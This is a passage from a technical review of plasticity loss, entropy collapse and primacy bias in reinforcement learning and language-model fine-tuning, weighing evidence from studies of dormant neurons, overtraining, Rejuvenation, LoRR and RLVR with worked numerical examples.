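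On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for simulated humanoid robots, ERA outperformed strong baselines such as soft actor-critic by more than 30 percent. It also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2025 by 37.4 percent. This gain is relative, and the test has 30 problems, so a rise from 15 to 20.6 percent, for example, would mean fewer than two more problems solved per attempt at the test.

ERA supports part of the inheritance view, since a minimum level of entropy helped in both settings. However, the function that enforces this minimum has to differ between continuous motor commands and a list of tokens.

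## Whether language models lose the ability to learn

Entropy collapse and plasticity loss can look the same on a training curve, because in both cases the reward stops rising. A network has lost plasticity if it learns poorly even from good data, but not if it merely lacks varied responses. Telling the two apart therefore requires a separate measurement.

### Measuring plasticity

The most direct way to test whether a network has lost the ability to learn is to train it on something new. Lyle and colleagues introduced the usual version of this test in 2022. Researchers copy the network at several points in training, train each copy on the same unrelated target for the same number of steps, and record the remaining error, called the capacity loss. If the error is 0.1 for an early copy and 0.4 for a later one, the network has become worse at learning. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity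 Loss on Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some researchers define plasticity by how well a network fits its training data, and others by how well it generalizes to new data.

The direct test requires extra training runs, so researchers often rely on signs they can read from the network. Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, count neurons that are nearly inactive compared with the rest of their layer. They give neuron $i$ in layer $\ell$ the score

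$$s_i^\ell = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\,|h_i^\ell(x)|}{\frac{1}{H^\ell}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x\,|h_k^\ell(x)|}$$

where $h_i^\ell(x)$ is the neuron's activation for input $x$ and $H^\ell$ is the number of neurons in the layer. A neuron is dormant if its score is at or below a threshold $\tau$ (tau). Suppose the four neurons of a layer have average absolute activations of 2, 1.5, 0.48 and 0.02. Their mean is 1, so the scores are the same four numbers, and only the last neuron is dormant at $\tau = 0.025$.

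Another sign is a low feature rank, which means that the last hidden layer uses few independent directions. One common measure counts the directions needed to capture 99 percent of the variation in the layer's activations. If all 512 neurons in a layer rise and fall together, the rank is 1, and the output layer receives only one number about each state.

Growing weights are a third sign. In a network with normalization layers, multiplying many of the weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but an update of the same size then has less effect. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 0.1 by 10 percent but a weight of 1 by only 1 percent.

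### Why networks in control RL lose plasticity

When Sokar and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents on Atari games, the share of dormant neurons rose steadily. Neurons that became dormant usually stayed that way, and removing them did not affect the score. But when a network with many dormant neurons had to learn something else, in this case to imitate a better agent, it got worse as it trained, while a freshly initialized network kept improving.

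To find out why neurons go dormant, Sokar and colleagues trained an image classifier. The number of dormant neurons fell while the labels stayed fixed and jumped each time they reshuffled the labels. Dormant neurons also accumulated in agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games, but the number of dormant neurons fell when the prediction targets were fixed too. Changes in the targets therefore seem to matter more than changes in the inputs.

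In Q-learning, the network's own predictions form part of its targets, so the targets move whenever the network changes. GRPO has no critic and no such targets. The correct answer to 17 × 24 remains 408 throughout training. GRPO's advantages change in size but keep the same sign. For example, a correct response has an advantage of about 1.73 when a quarter of the group is correct and 0.58 when three quarters are. If changing targets are the main cause of dormant neurons, RLVR with GRPO should produce fewer of them than Q-learning does.

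Reusing data is another risk factor. Sokar and colleagues found more dormant neurons when they made more gradient updates per step of experience. Their remedy, ReDo, periodically gives dormant neurons new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, which leaves the network's output almost unchanged. With ReDo, agents could reuse data heavily without the usual drop in performance.

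Dormancy also depends on the network's activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its output. ReLU, a common choice, outputs exactly zero for any negative input. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026), PPO accumulated dormant neurons in every continual-learning task that used ReLU. It accumulated almost none in HalfCheetah, a simulated robot task where the network used the smoother tanh. Language models typically use smooth functions too, so few of their neurons should be completely inactive.

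### A collapse with high entropy

In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) tested whether PPO's policy network deteriorates too, although it does not predict its own future values. They trained agents on six Atari games and four simulated robots, using both ReLU and tanh activations for each robot. The policy's feature rank declined in five of the six games and seven of the eight robot setups. Its capacity loss rose, most sharply around the time the rank collapsed. Performance also collapsed in three games and three robot tasks.

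Moalla and colleagues found that the rank fell sooner with more passes over each batch, but long enough runs collapsed with every number of passes they tried. Language-model trainers usually take only one to four gradient steps per batch, which should slow any similar decline but might not prevent it.

This collapse leaves the policy with high entropy. The logits $z$ come from the last layer's features $\phi(s)$ through a set of weights $W$ and constants $b$:

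$$z(s) = W\phi(s) + b$$

If every feature neuron is dead, $\phi(s)$ is zero in every state and only $b$ remains. With two actions and constants of 0 and 0.2, the policy chooses the actions 45 and 55 percent of the time, whatever is on the screen. An entropy bonus would not help, because the entropy is already 0.688, close to the maximum of 0.693. A language model in this condition would produce the same next-token probabilities after every prompt, unlike in entropy collapse, where responses are confident and repetitive.

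PPO's clipping is meant to stop sudden changes to the policy, but it fails when states share nearly the same features. Suppose the last layer has one working neuron, with an activation of 2 in state $x$ and 1 in state $y$. The policy gives the left button a probability of 0.5 in both states, and pressing left has a positive advantage. Clipping removes the incentive to raise that probability above 0.6, which is 1.2 times its original value. State $x$ reaches this limit when $y$ is at only 0.55. Updates from $y$ continue to change the same weights, so by the time $y$ reaches 0.6, $x$ has risen to 0.69, or 1.38 times its original probability.

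Moalla and colleagues found the same pattern in real training, where probability ratios moved furthest outside the clipping range around the time performance collapsed. They proposed penalizing changes in the inputs to the feature neurons during each round of updates. This penalty raised the feature rank and prevented the collapse in the two Atari games where they examined it most closely. But they used small networks without normalization layers or weight decay, which are both common in language models, and they did not test transformers, the type of network language models use.

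### Plasticity after long pretraining

Some of the clearest evidence of plasticity loss in language models comes from pretraining. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge trained transformers on eight languages in turn, using 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and measured the area under its error curve, which is smaller when the error is lower or falls sooner.

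At first, pretraining on other languages usually helped the larger models learn Vietnamese. Eventually the trend reversed at all eight sizes, from 5 million to 314 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary). The reversal came later in larger models and approximately followed

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins and $P$ is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model delays the decline by a factor of only 1.77, because the exponent is less than 1. The formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. That is 1,800 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and about 1,290 for the larger one.

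Developers have already passed these thresholds. Meta trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. But the prediction for a seven-billion-parameter model extrapolates to 22 times the size of the largest model in the experiment. The formula also predicts when the decline begins, but not how serious it will be. In the 314-million-parameter model, the area first shrank by more than 1.5 percent, so a model past its best point can still learn Vietnamese better than it did after the first cycle.

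Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues reset the optimizer before each language, so optimizer state left over from earlier languages does not explain the decline. Models of 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also lost plasticity when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so sudden changes of language do not fully explain it either. The decline on mixed languages was slower in the largest of these models.

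The relationship with size is different in control RL. In *Network Sparsity Unlocks the Scaling Potential of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large dense networks developed more dormant neurons in the critic, and their gradients shrank late in training. Size alone therefore does not protect a network, and the type of network and the training signal probably matter too.

The signs that control researchers use were also unreliable in these transformers. More than 95 percent of the neurons in one layer of the 53-million-parameter model became dormant. But in the 12-million-parameter model, which lost more plasticity, the share of dormant neurons did not rise after the fifth cycle, even though learning kept getting worse. Counting dormant neurons is therefore not enough to show whether a language model has lost the ability to learn. The average weight of the 106-million-parameter model fell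 for 12 cycles while its plasticity declined.

### Harder to fine-tune, or easier to damage?

Long pretraining can also make fine-tuning less successful without making the network slower to learn. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. After fine-tuning on instructions, however, the 3-trillion-token version scored lower than the 2.3-trillion-token version, by up to 3 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and by about 2 percent on ARC, a set of science questions.

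Springer and colleagues attribute this to models growing more sensitive to weight changes as pretraining continues. They trained small models on different amounts of text and added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise did more damage to models with longer pretraining. Fine-tuning at a given learning rate also erased more of what these models had learned in pretraining.

This differs from the usual form of plasticity loss, in which a network changes too little in response to new data. An overtrained network loses old abilities when it changes. The two can occur together. At high learning rates, longer pretraining eventually worsened the small models' results on the fine-tuning task itself. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat overtraining as a case of plasticity loss, and their formula roughly matches the point at which OLMo-1B's performance began to decline. They also note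 that Springer and colleagues found no consistent decline in seven-billion-parameter models after 2 trillion tokens, which agrees with the formula.

Springer and colleagues left reinforcement learning to future work. In their results, larger changes to the weights during fine-tuning did more damage, so reinforcement learning may do less harm than supervised fine-tuning if it changes the weights less.

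### Too much supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

Runze Liu and colleagues studied the step between SFT and reinforcement learning in EvoLM-4B, a four-billion-parameter model whose pretraining data excluded the evaluation problems. They fine-tuned it on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs (passes over the data), with no weight decay and a constant learning rate, then trained each version with GRPO.

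| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| SFT training loss | 0.111 | 0.002 |
| Entropy before RL | 0.184 | 0.024 |
| MATH-500 before RL, one attempt (%) | 15.2 | 15.8 |
| MATH-500 before RL, several attempts (%) | 30.5 | 27.0 |
| Average over five math benchmarks before RL (%) | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| The same average after RL (%) | 20.0 | 17.5 |

The 32-epoch model scored slightly higher than the 2-epoch model before reinforcement learning, but it gained 5.7 points from it, compared with 9.2 for the 2-epoch model. Choosing the checkpoint with the best SFT score would therefore have given the worse final model.

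After long SFT, the model's gradients were larger throughout reinforcement learning, yet its weights moved less. This can happen because Adam and similar optimizers, which are common in language model training, divide each gradient by its typical recent size, so making every gradient 10 times as large hardly changes the steps. If the gradients also keep changing direction, the steps partly cancel. Runze Liu and colleagues link the large gradients to the abrupt effects of small weight changes after long SFT.

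They call the smaller gain a loss of plasticity, but low entropy could also explain it, since a model trained with GRPO learns little when its responses are nearly identical. The 32-epoch model still had some useful variety in its responses. When allowed several attempts per problem, it scored only 3.5 points lower on MATH-500 than the 2-epoch model, despite having 87 percent less entropy. However, MATH-500 may not reflect how varied its responses were on the training problems.

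The KL penalty may also have slowed learning. Runze Liu and colleagues used one in the reinforcement learning stage. Such a penalty usually measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model, which is the model at the start of that stage. Suppose training would benefit from raising an alternative token's probability to 10 percent. If the reference model gives that token 5 percent, the KL divergence at that step is 0.02. If an overconfident reference model gives it 0.1 percent, the divergence is 0.37, about 18 times as much. The penalty could therefore slow learning even if the policy's network is fully able to learn.

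Two experiments would help separate these explanations. In the first, the 32-epoch model would train on responses sampled at a higher temperature, which adds variety without changing the weights. For example, if a token has a probability of 99 percent and only one alternative, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers its probability to 91 percent. If this restored most of the missing gain, low entropy was probably responsible. In the second, both models would learn a new task from correct examples, which requires no exploration. If the 32-epoch model still learned more slowly, the network itself had become less able to learn.

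### What Rejuvenation restores

Runze Liu and colleagues propose a remedy called Rejuvenation. It first averages the overtrained model with the base model, which by default moves every weight halfway back to its value before SFT. It then finds the tokens where SFT changed entropy the most and estimates how much each neuron contributed to the model's confidence in them. Finally, it restores the base values of the neurons with the largest contributions, about 1 percent for each token in the main experiments.

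| Average score (%) | Math before RL | Math after RL | Multiple choice after RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs of SFT | 10.8 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| 32 epochs of SFT | 11.8 | 17.5 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs, averaging only | – | 19.3 | 14.8 |
| 32 epochs, full Rejuvenation | 8.1 | 19.7 | 15.3 |

Rejuvenation lowered the math score before reinforcement learning but raised the final score by 2.2 points, almost to the level of the 2-epoch model. Averaging alone accounted for 1.8 of those points, and the neuron reset added little. Over all eight benchmarks, resetting 1 or 2 percent of neurons per token improved on averaging alone, but resetting 0.5 or 4 percent made the result worse.

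Runze Liu and colleagues also report better generalization, based on three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics. This evidence is weak because the scores are close to or below what guessing would produce. After Rejuvenation and reinforcement learning, the model scored 12.9 percent on GPQA-Diamond and 26.2 percent on ARC-Challenge, which mostly offer four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent. It scored 6.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options, so guessing would score about 10 percent. Differences between scores this low could easily reflect how often the model gave an answer in the required format.

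Rejuvenation had mixed effects on Qwen3-8B, which Runze Liu and colleagues trained to handle customer requests with software tools. It raised the overtrained model's final success rate from 70.3 to 77.0 percent on retail tasks but lowered it from 19.9 to 17.5 percent on airline tasks. The moderately trained model reached 78.3 percent on retail tasks and 16.1 percent on airline tasks.

Most of the benefit therefore came from partly undoing SFT, which reduces both overfitting and overconfidence. Rejuvenation is useful when the only available checkpoint is overtrained, but its success does not show that the network had lost the ability to learn.

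An experiment that repairs one specific part of the network gives better evidence. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, focus on the output layer, which turns the network's internal features into logits. During training, the error signal has to pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network. For a target token $y$, the signal that gets through is

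$$W^\top(e_y - \pi)$$

where $W$ holds the output layer's weights, $\pi$ the predicted probabilities, and $e_y$ is 1 for the target token and 0 for all others. Suppose the model gives the answer 398 a probability of 0.9 and the correct answer, 408, a probability of 0.1, and treats each number as one token. The signal is then 0.9 times the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors. If earlier training has made those vectors nearly identical, almost nothing reaches the lower layers, however wrong the prediction is.

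Ren and colleagues found that this signal weakened over long training as the model became worse at learning new tasks. Restoring the output layer recovered part of the lost ability, and it helped more where the signal had weakened more. This suggests a fault in the network that low entropy alone would not explain.

### Does reinforcement learning itself reduce plasticity?

Few researchers have directly measured dormant neurons, feature rank or the ability to fit new targets during RLHF or RLVR. Zichuan Liu and colleagues counted dormant neurons during DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse responses. In Llama-3.2-3B, the share of dormant neurons rose from 7 to 59 percent over 200 steps. In Qwen-2.5-3B, it rose from 15 to 44 percent and then fell unevenly to 26 percent. They defined dormancy by how little a neuron's activation varies between tokens, so these figures are not comparable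 with those of Sokar and colleagues. Dormancy tracked learning poorly in pretraining, so these increases are a reason to test for plasticity loss but do not prove it.

Schulz (2026) measured later learning directly in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. He made identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B and trained them on a text game in which the model chooses A or B twice. One copy usually received a reward for answering B and then A. Its twin received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it answered. A third group had no reward training but, like the others, kept practicing a separate game. Each copy then learned a new version of the game with different answer tokens and, in most tests, a different correct sequence.

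The copies whose rewards depended on their answers learned fastest. Over the 32 updates of the test, their average improvement in expected reward was 3.8 percentage points greater than that of the copies without reward training. The copies whose rewards were unrelated to their answers learned about as fast as those without reward training (a difference of 0.6 points, 95 percent confidence interval −0.2 to 1.5). In this experiment, reinforcement learning with informative rewards increased plasticity, and uninformative rewards did little or no harm to it.

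Part of the advantage came from practicing different answers. Another group of copies, trained to imitate the successful copies' answers without receiving their rewards, gained almost as much. Schulz therefore ran a second experiment in which both twins trained on identical answers and received the same number of rewards, but only one twin's rewards depended on the answers. That twin later learned a new three-step task faster in all 16 pairs, by an average of 8.7 percentage points.

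The model's current answers were a poor guide to how fast it would learn. For two of the four target sequences in the first experiment, the faster learners started behind their twins. Schulz approximated each twin by its starting answers and by how much a small change in the weights would alter them. This approximation predicted the faster learners' advantage well, but the predicted advantage almost disappeared when both twins were given the starting model's response to weight changes. The advantage therefore came mostly from how the twins' answers responded to weight changes, which an ordinary benchmark does not measure.

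These results show that reinforcement learning need not reduce plasticity, but they do not rule out a loss in longer runs. The reward training lasted only 64 updates, changed only part of the network and used very simple tasks. Schulz also gave each copy a new optimizer and standardized the scale of some weights before the test. These steps made the comparison fairer, but they could have removed two ways in which real training slows later learning.

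### Long runs that stall and recover

NVIDIA researchers tested much longer training in *Scaling Up RL* (Mingjie Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training sometimes stalled. For example, performance on programming problems suddenly dropped when they extended the first stage.

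To fix this, they replaced the reference model in the KL penalty with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimizer's stored averages, but left the policy's own weights unchanged. Validation scores began to rise again in the second stage, which otherwise used the same setup as the first. Later stages also changed the data, the rewards or the number of responses per prompt, so they provide less evidence about the effect of the reset.

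The same weights resumed learning after the reset, so they probably had not lost the ability to learn. Mingjie Liu and colleagues blame the KL penalty for the stall. As the policy moved away from its original reference, the penalty took up a growing share of the training objective and left less room for improvement. Replacing the reference brings the penalty back to zero. The experiment did not separate this change from the optimizer reset, which may also have helped.

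NVIDIA's method resets the reference model to the current policy, whereas Rejuvenation moves the policy back toward an earlier model. If a run stalls because of the KL penalty, returning the weights to their earlier values would discard progress unnecessarily.

The model also learned instruction following, which the researchers added only in the third stage, so it could still learn a new kind of task after substantial reinforcement learning. But the researchers did not compare how quickly it learned with how quickly a fresh copy did, and they could have missed a moderate loss of plasticity.

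*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) found that models failed to learn many hard problems even when some sampled responses were correct. Low entropy cannot fully explain this, because GRPO had both right and wrong responses to compare. The gradients from these problems had little in common with those from other problems, and the solutions did not generalize. The paper attributes the difficulty to the model's internal representations. This is a loss of plasticity only if an earlier version of the model could have learned the same problems.

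A model can also stop solving problems it once solved. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) attributes this mainly to interference, in which learning some problems lowers the chance of solving others. Because the model trains on its own responses, the problems it already tends to solve get more reinforcement than the rest. Pass@$k$ can therefore fall while the network still learns readily, because it is learning from too narrow a set of successes.

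## Whether early training limits what a model learns later

A network may learn a new task poorly because of the total amount of earlier training or because of one small part of it. Primacy bias is the second case, in which the network overfits its first experiences and then learns less from everything that follows. To demonstrate primacy bias, researchers have to change the early training while keeping the later training the same.

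### Overfitting to the first hundred steps

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tests whether early training limits later learning, using soft actor-critic on a simulated four-legged robot learning to run. Soft actor-critic stores every transition (a state, an action, the reward and the next state) in a replay buffer and trains on random samples from it. One agent trained normally, with one update per step. Another collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then continued normally. The second agent still had not recovered after nearly a million new transitions.

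Nikishin and colleagues tested whether the second agent failed only because it moved so badly that its data contained nothing useful. They took an agent that performed poorly because it made nine updates per step, and gave its buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent's performance rose quickly and approached the best possible. The old agent's data were therefore good enough, but its network could no longer learn from them.

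### Why heavy reuse makes the bias worse

Suppose the buffer grows by one transition per step, and each update draws a random batch of $B$ transitions. If the agent makes $R$ updates per step, then by step $T$ it has trained on the transition from step $i$ about

$$R\,B\sum_{t=i}^{T}\frac{1}{t} \approx R\,B\,\ln\frac{T}{i}$$

times. With one update per step and batches of 256, an agent that runs for a million steps uses the transition from step 100 about 2,360 times and the one from step 100,000 about 590 times. The early transition has been in the buffer longer, and at first it shared the buffer with few others.

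More updates per step increase the use of early and late transitions by the same factor, but they also make the network train more intensively on its first few transitions before others arrive. By step 1,000, the agent has used the transition from step 100 about 590 times at one update per step and about 18,900 times at 32. If it has overfitted by then, it also collects worse data, which makes recovery harder.

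GRPO largely avoids this buildup. The same problem, such as 17 × 24, may appear on every pass through the training set, but the model writes new responses to it each time.

### Resets that keep the data

Since a new network could learn from the old buffer, Nikishin and colleagues proposed resetting part or all of the network at regular intervals while keeping the buffer. The table gives the average score over the middle half of all runs, using the best settings they found with and without resets.

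| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| Soft actor-critic, simulated robots | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

Resets helped more when agents reused data more. At 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled soft actor-critic's performance. Performance dropped after each reset, then recovered within a few thousand steps. This recovery depended on keeping the replay buffer, and emptying it along with the reset did great harm. Clearing the optimizer's stored averages made almost no difference. Weight penalties and dropout, two standard methods for reducing overfitting, did not remove the bias.

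Resets may repair more than overfitting. In some runs, the critic's predictions grew far too large and did not return to normal until the critic was reset, even after hundreds of thousands of further updates. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) repeated the priming experiment on a simpler robot task to look for its root causes, focusing on this kind of value divergence. If a diverging critic causes much of the damage, GRPO avoids that damage because it has no critic.

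### Priming a language model

Zichuan Liu and colleagues adapted the priming experiment to direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO needs no critic and no separate reward model during training. For each prompt $x$ it uses a better response $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$, and minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

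The bracket measures how much more the policy favors the better response over the worse one than the reference model does. For 17 × 24, $y_w$ might be a solution that ends in 408 and $y_l$ one that ends in 398. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the bracket is 0 and $\sigma$ is 0.5. The strength of the update is proportional to $1-\sigma$, so it weakens as the bracket grows.

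With the $\beta$ of 0.01 that Zichuan Liu and colleagues used, the push from each update weakens very slowly. The bracketed term has to reach about 220 before $1-\sigma$ drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Repeated updates on the same pair therefore keep pushing the model long after it prefers the right answer.

Researchers trained two copies of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on mathematical preference pairs. The first copy trained in the usual way, with one update per batch. The second made 200 updates on one small batch before training on the remaining data. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the second copy never caught up with the first in mathematics.

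This resembles the robot result, but the primed language model had much less opportunity to recover. The paper's default setup makes one pass through 8,000 pairs in batches of 128, or about 63 updates. If the priming experiment used the same setup, the model received three times as many updates on the small batch as on all the other data. The robot agent received 100,000 priming updates and then nearly a million normal ones. The language-model result therefore shows damage that outlasts a short fine-tuning run, but the damage may not be permanent.

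In online RLVR, a model trains on its own responses. The later data in this experiment did not depend on what the model had learned, so the experiment could not show whether an overfitted model becomes even worse by training on its own poor responses. Zichuan Liu and colleagues list PPO and RLVR as largely unexplored.

A small piece of evidence from RLVR goes against this. Chen, He and Zhao changed their batch sizes so that GRPO made more or fewer updates on each set of responses. This did not significantly change which problems the model failed to learn. Reusing responses more heavily might still do harm, but the ordinary amount of reuse did not explain these failures.

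### What LoRR's reset contributes

By default, LoRR makes three training passes over each batch of prompts. Before each pass, the model writes five new responses per prompt, a reward model picks the best and worst, and LoRR moves some weights halfway back to their initial values.

Zichuan Liu and colleagues compared LoRR with a version that, like LoRR, collected new responses three times but never reset anything. LoRR's average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 0.2 to 3.8 points higher in all 15 combinations of three models and five preference-training methods. The smallest gains are weak evidence, because one more correct answer on the 40-problem AMC23 test raises the average by 0.4 points.

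LoRR also mixes in older data and adds an SFT loss, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of the weight reset. Varying only the reset gives better evidence. In Llama-3.2-3B, the reset worked best when applied to the output matrix of each attention layer, which combines the information the layer has gathered from earlier tokens.

| Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy (%) | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
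| Before fine-tuning | 37.7 | 35.1 |
| LoRR without a weight reset | 41.7 | 36.1 |
| Attention output matrices halfway back | 43.0 | 37.9 |
| Attention output matrices all the way back | 38.3 | 35.3 |
| All layers halfway back | 37.8 | 36.5 |

The partial reset added 1.3 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and 1.8 on MATH. Moving every layer halfway back removed almost all the progress on GSM8K. In control tasks, resetting whole networks worked well for soft actor-critic.

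The gain could come from undoing overfitting or only from staying near the initial model. To separate these explanations, Zichuan Liu and colleagues also trained with plain DPO and a larger $\beta$, which penalizes distance from the reference model more strongly. The best of these runs averaged 27.5 percent on Llama, compared with 28.4 for LoRR, and 39.6 percent on Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 39.9. However, in their main results they report only 37.95 percent for LoRR on the same Qwen model with DPO, which would put the stronger penalty ahead. The evidence that a reset does something a penalty cannot therefore comes mostly from Llama.

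Results are also mixed across five Qwen3 models of different sizes. LoRR raised the average score on GSM8K and MATH from 22.6 to 30.2 percent at 0.6 billion parameters and from 48.0 to 60.5 percent at 14 billion, but lowered it slightly at 1.7 billion and by 2.4 points at 8 billion. Even with resets, ten passes over each batch gave worse results than three or five.

### Pretraining as the early experience

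Nguyen and colleagues ask whether the early experience that holds a model back is pretraining itself. Nobody can easily rerun the pretraining of a large model with different data, so they began with a small image classifier that learned to recognize the ten handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. They made some digits much more common than others in its pretraining data. The $i$-th most common digit appeared with probability

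$$p_i \propto i^{-\beta}$$

where $\beta$ here controls the imbalance. At $\beta = 1.2$, the most common digit makes up about 41 percent of the images and the rarest about 3 percent.

They then trained the classifier with GRPO, giving a reward of 1 for the correct digit. When this second stage used mostly common digits, or all digits equally, pass@$k$ fell. When it used mostly rare digits, pass@$k$ rose at first, then fell as the classifier forgot the common ones. The classifier also needed more GRPO steps to learn the rare digits when pretraining was more imbalanced. Pass@$k$ did not fall this way in networks that began GRPO with random weights.

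This experiment isolates pretraining as a cause, but the features learned in pretraining may not be the only reason. A network that guesses evenly among ten digits has a pass@50 of $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 99 percent, before it has learned anything. A pretrained classifier that confidently mistakes a rare digit for a common one starts with far less randomness. The random start therefore both removes the old features and adds exploration.

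### How far RLVR moves a model from its starting point

To see whether large models behave similarly, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well a linear approximation describes fine-tuned language models. They measured how much each weight in published checkpoints had changed from the starting model. They then used the starting model's gradients to predict the outputs, assuming that outputs change in proportion to the weight changes. The KL divergence below compares the real next-token probabilities with the predicted ones.

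| Fine-tuned model | Training | KL from linear prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO, mathematics | 0.042 |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | DAPO, mathematics | 0.052 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | GRPO, mathematics | 0.06 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | GRPO, code | 0.125 |
| DS-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | SFT, mixed | 12.73 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | SFT, mathematics and code | 17.946 |

If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 percent and another gives them 78 and 22 percent, the divergence is about 0.05. At a divergence of 12.7, the linear prediction gives the tokens that the real model favors a probability of only a few in a million. RLVR also left the models' internal features nearly unchanged, while SFT changed them much more.

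The near-linear behavior is well supported in these checkpoints, but the type of training may not fully explain the contrast between RLVR and SFT. A linear approximation fits any network that moves a short enough distance, and these SFT runs may have moved the models further. A fairer test would use SFT and RLVR to move the same model equally far. The share of weights that changed doesn't show whether distance explains the contrast. Among the models trained from Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT left 69.5 percent of weights unchanged and GRPO left 79.9 percent, even though their divergences were 17.9 and 0.042, respectively.

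### Training on easy or hard problems

If a model mostly reuses old features, training on problems it already nearly solves should sharpen those features, while harder problems might force it to develop new ones. Nguyen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on MATH and removed the problems it still never solved. They ranked the rest by its success rate and trained separate copies of the original model for 512 steps on easy problems, hard problems or the full training set. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the full set and on hard problems.

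| Pass@128 (%) | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before RLVR | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Qwen, full set | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Qwen, easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Qwen, hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Llama, before RLVR | 61.0 | 51.4 | 91.3 |
| Llama, full set | 50.4 | 51.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama, hard problems | 57.8 | 51.6 | 89.1 |

Training on hard problems preserved pass@128 better than training on the full set in all six comparisons. But it rarely raised pass@128 much above the original model's. Qwen's gain on MATH-500 was one problem out of 500, and Llama's pass@128 fell on two of the three benchmarks. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the runs with different random seeds.

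Pass@128 may also have been preserved because the model hardly changed, since hard problems produced smaller gradients and little improvement in training reward. But a separate analysis suggests some new learning. On problems that the original Qwen model had failed in every sample, pass@128 rose steadily during training on hard problems. Lucky samples are unlikely to explain this rise, because training on the full set brought no such improvement.

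When training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot easy problems. The linear approximation also began to fail. The model can therefore move away from its pretrained features if training lasts long enough, but here it lost old abilities in the process.

### Two meanings of primacy bias

The best evidence from Nikishin and colleagues is that a new network learns more from the same data than the old one does. Nguyen and colleagues found something similar in their digit experiment, where the randomly initialized classifier kept its pass@$k$. A randomly initialized language model would fail this comparison, because it would almost never write a correct solution to 17 × 24, so RLVR would give it almost nothing to learn from.

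Pretraining can make some problems slow to learn and still leave the model far better off than no pretraining would. This slowness doesn't require overfitting, since the pretrained features may be excellent for most text but poorly suited to a few hard problems. So Nguyen and colleagues' claim is better read as a new use of the name than as a return of the failure found in robots.

Their usage is closer to a broader definition in *What can grokking teach us about learning under non-stationarity?* (Lyle, Sokar and colleagues, 2026), where primacy bias means that early training data makes a network generalize worse on later tasks. Lyle and colleagues connect it to grokking, in which a network first memorizes its training data and only much later learns features that generalize.

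*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) provides direct evidence of this broader effect in language-model pretraining. It studied models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on one kind of data and then another. Substantial early training, even on useful data, could make it harder for the smaller models to fit the later kind. Larger models were less vulnerable and appeared to use sets of neurons that overlapped less for the two kinds. If the same holds during RLVR, this form of the bias should weaken as models grow.

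### A curriculum that the model makes for itself

Even when trainers choose problems at random from a fixed dataset, the problems that actually teach the model change as it improves. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $G$ responses contains both right and wrong ones, as GRPO requires, is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

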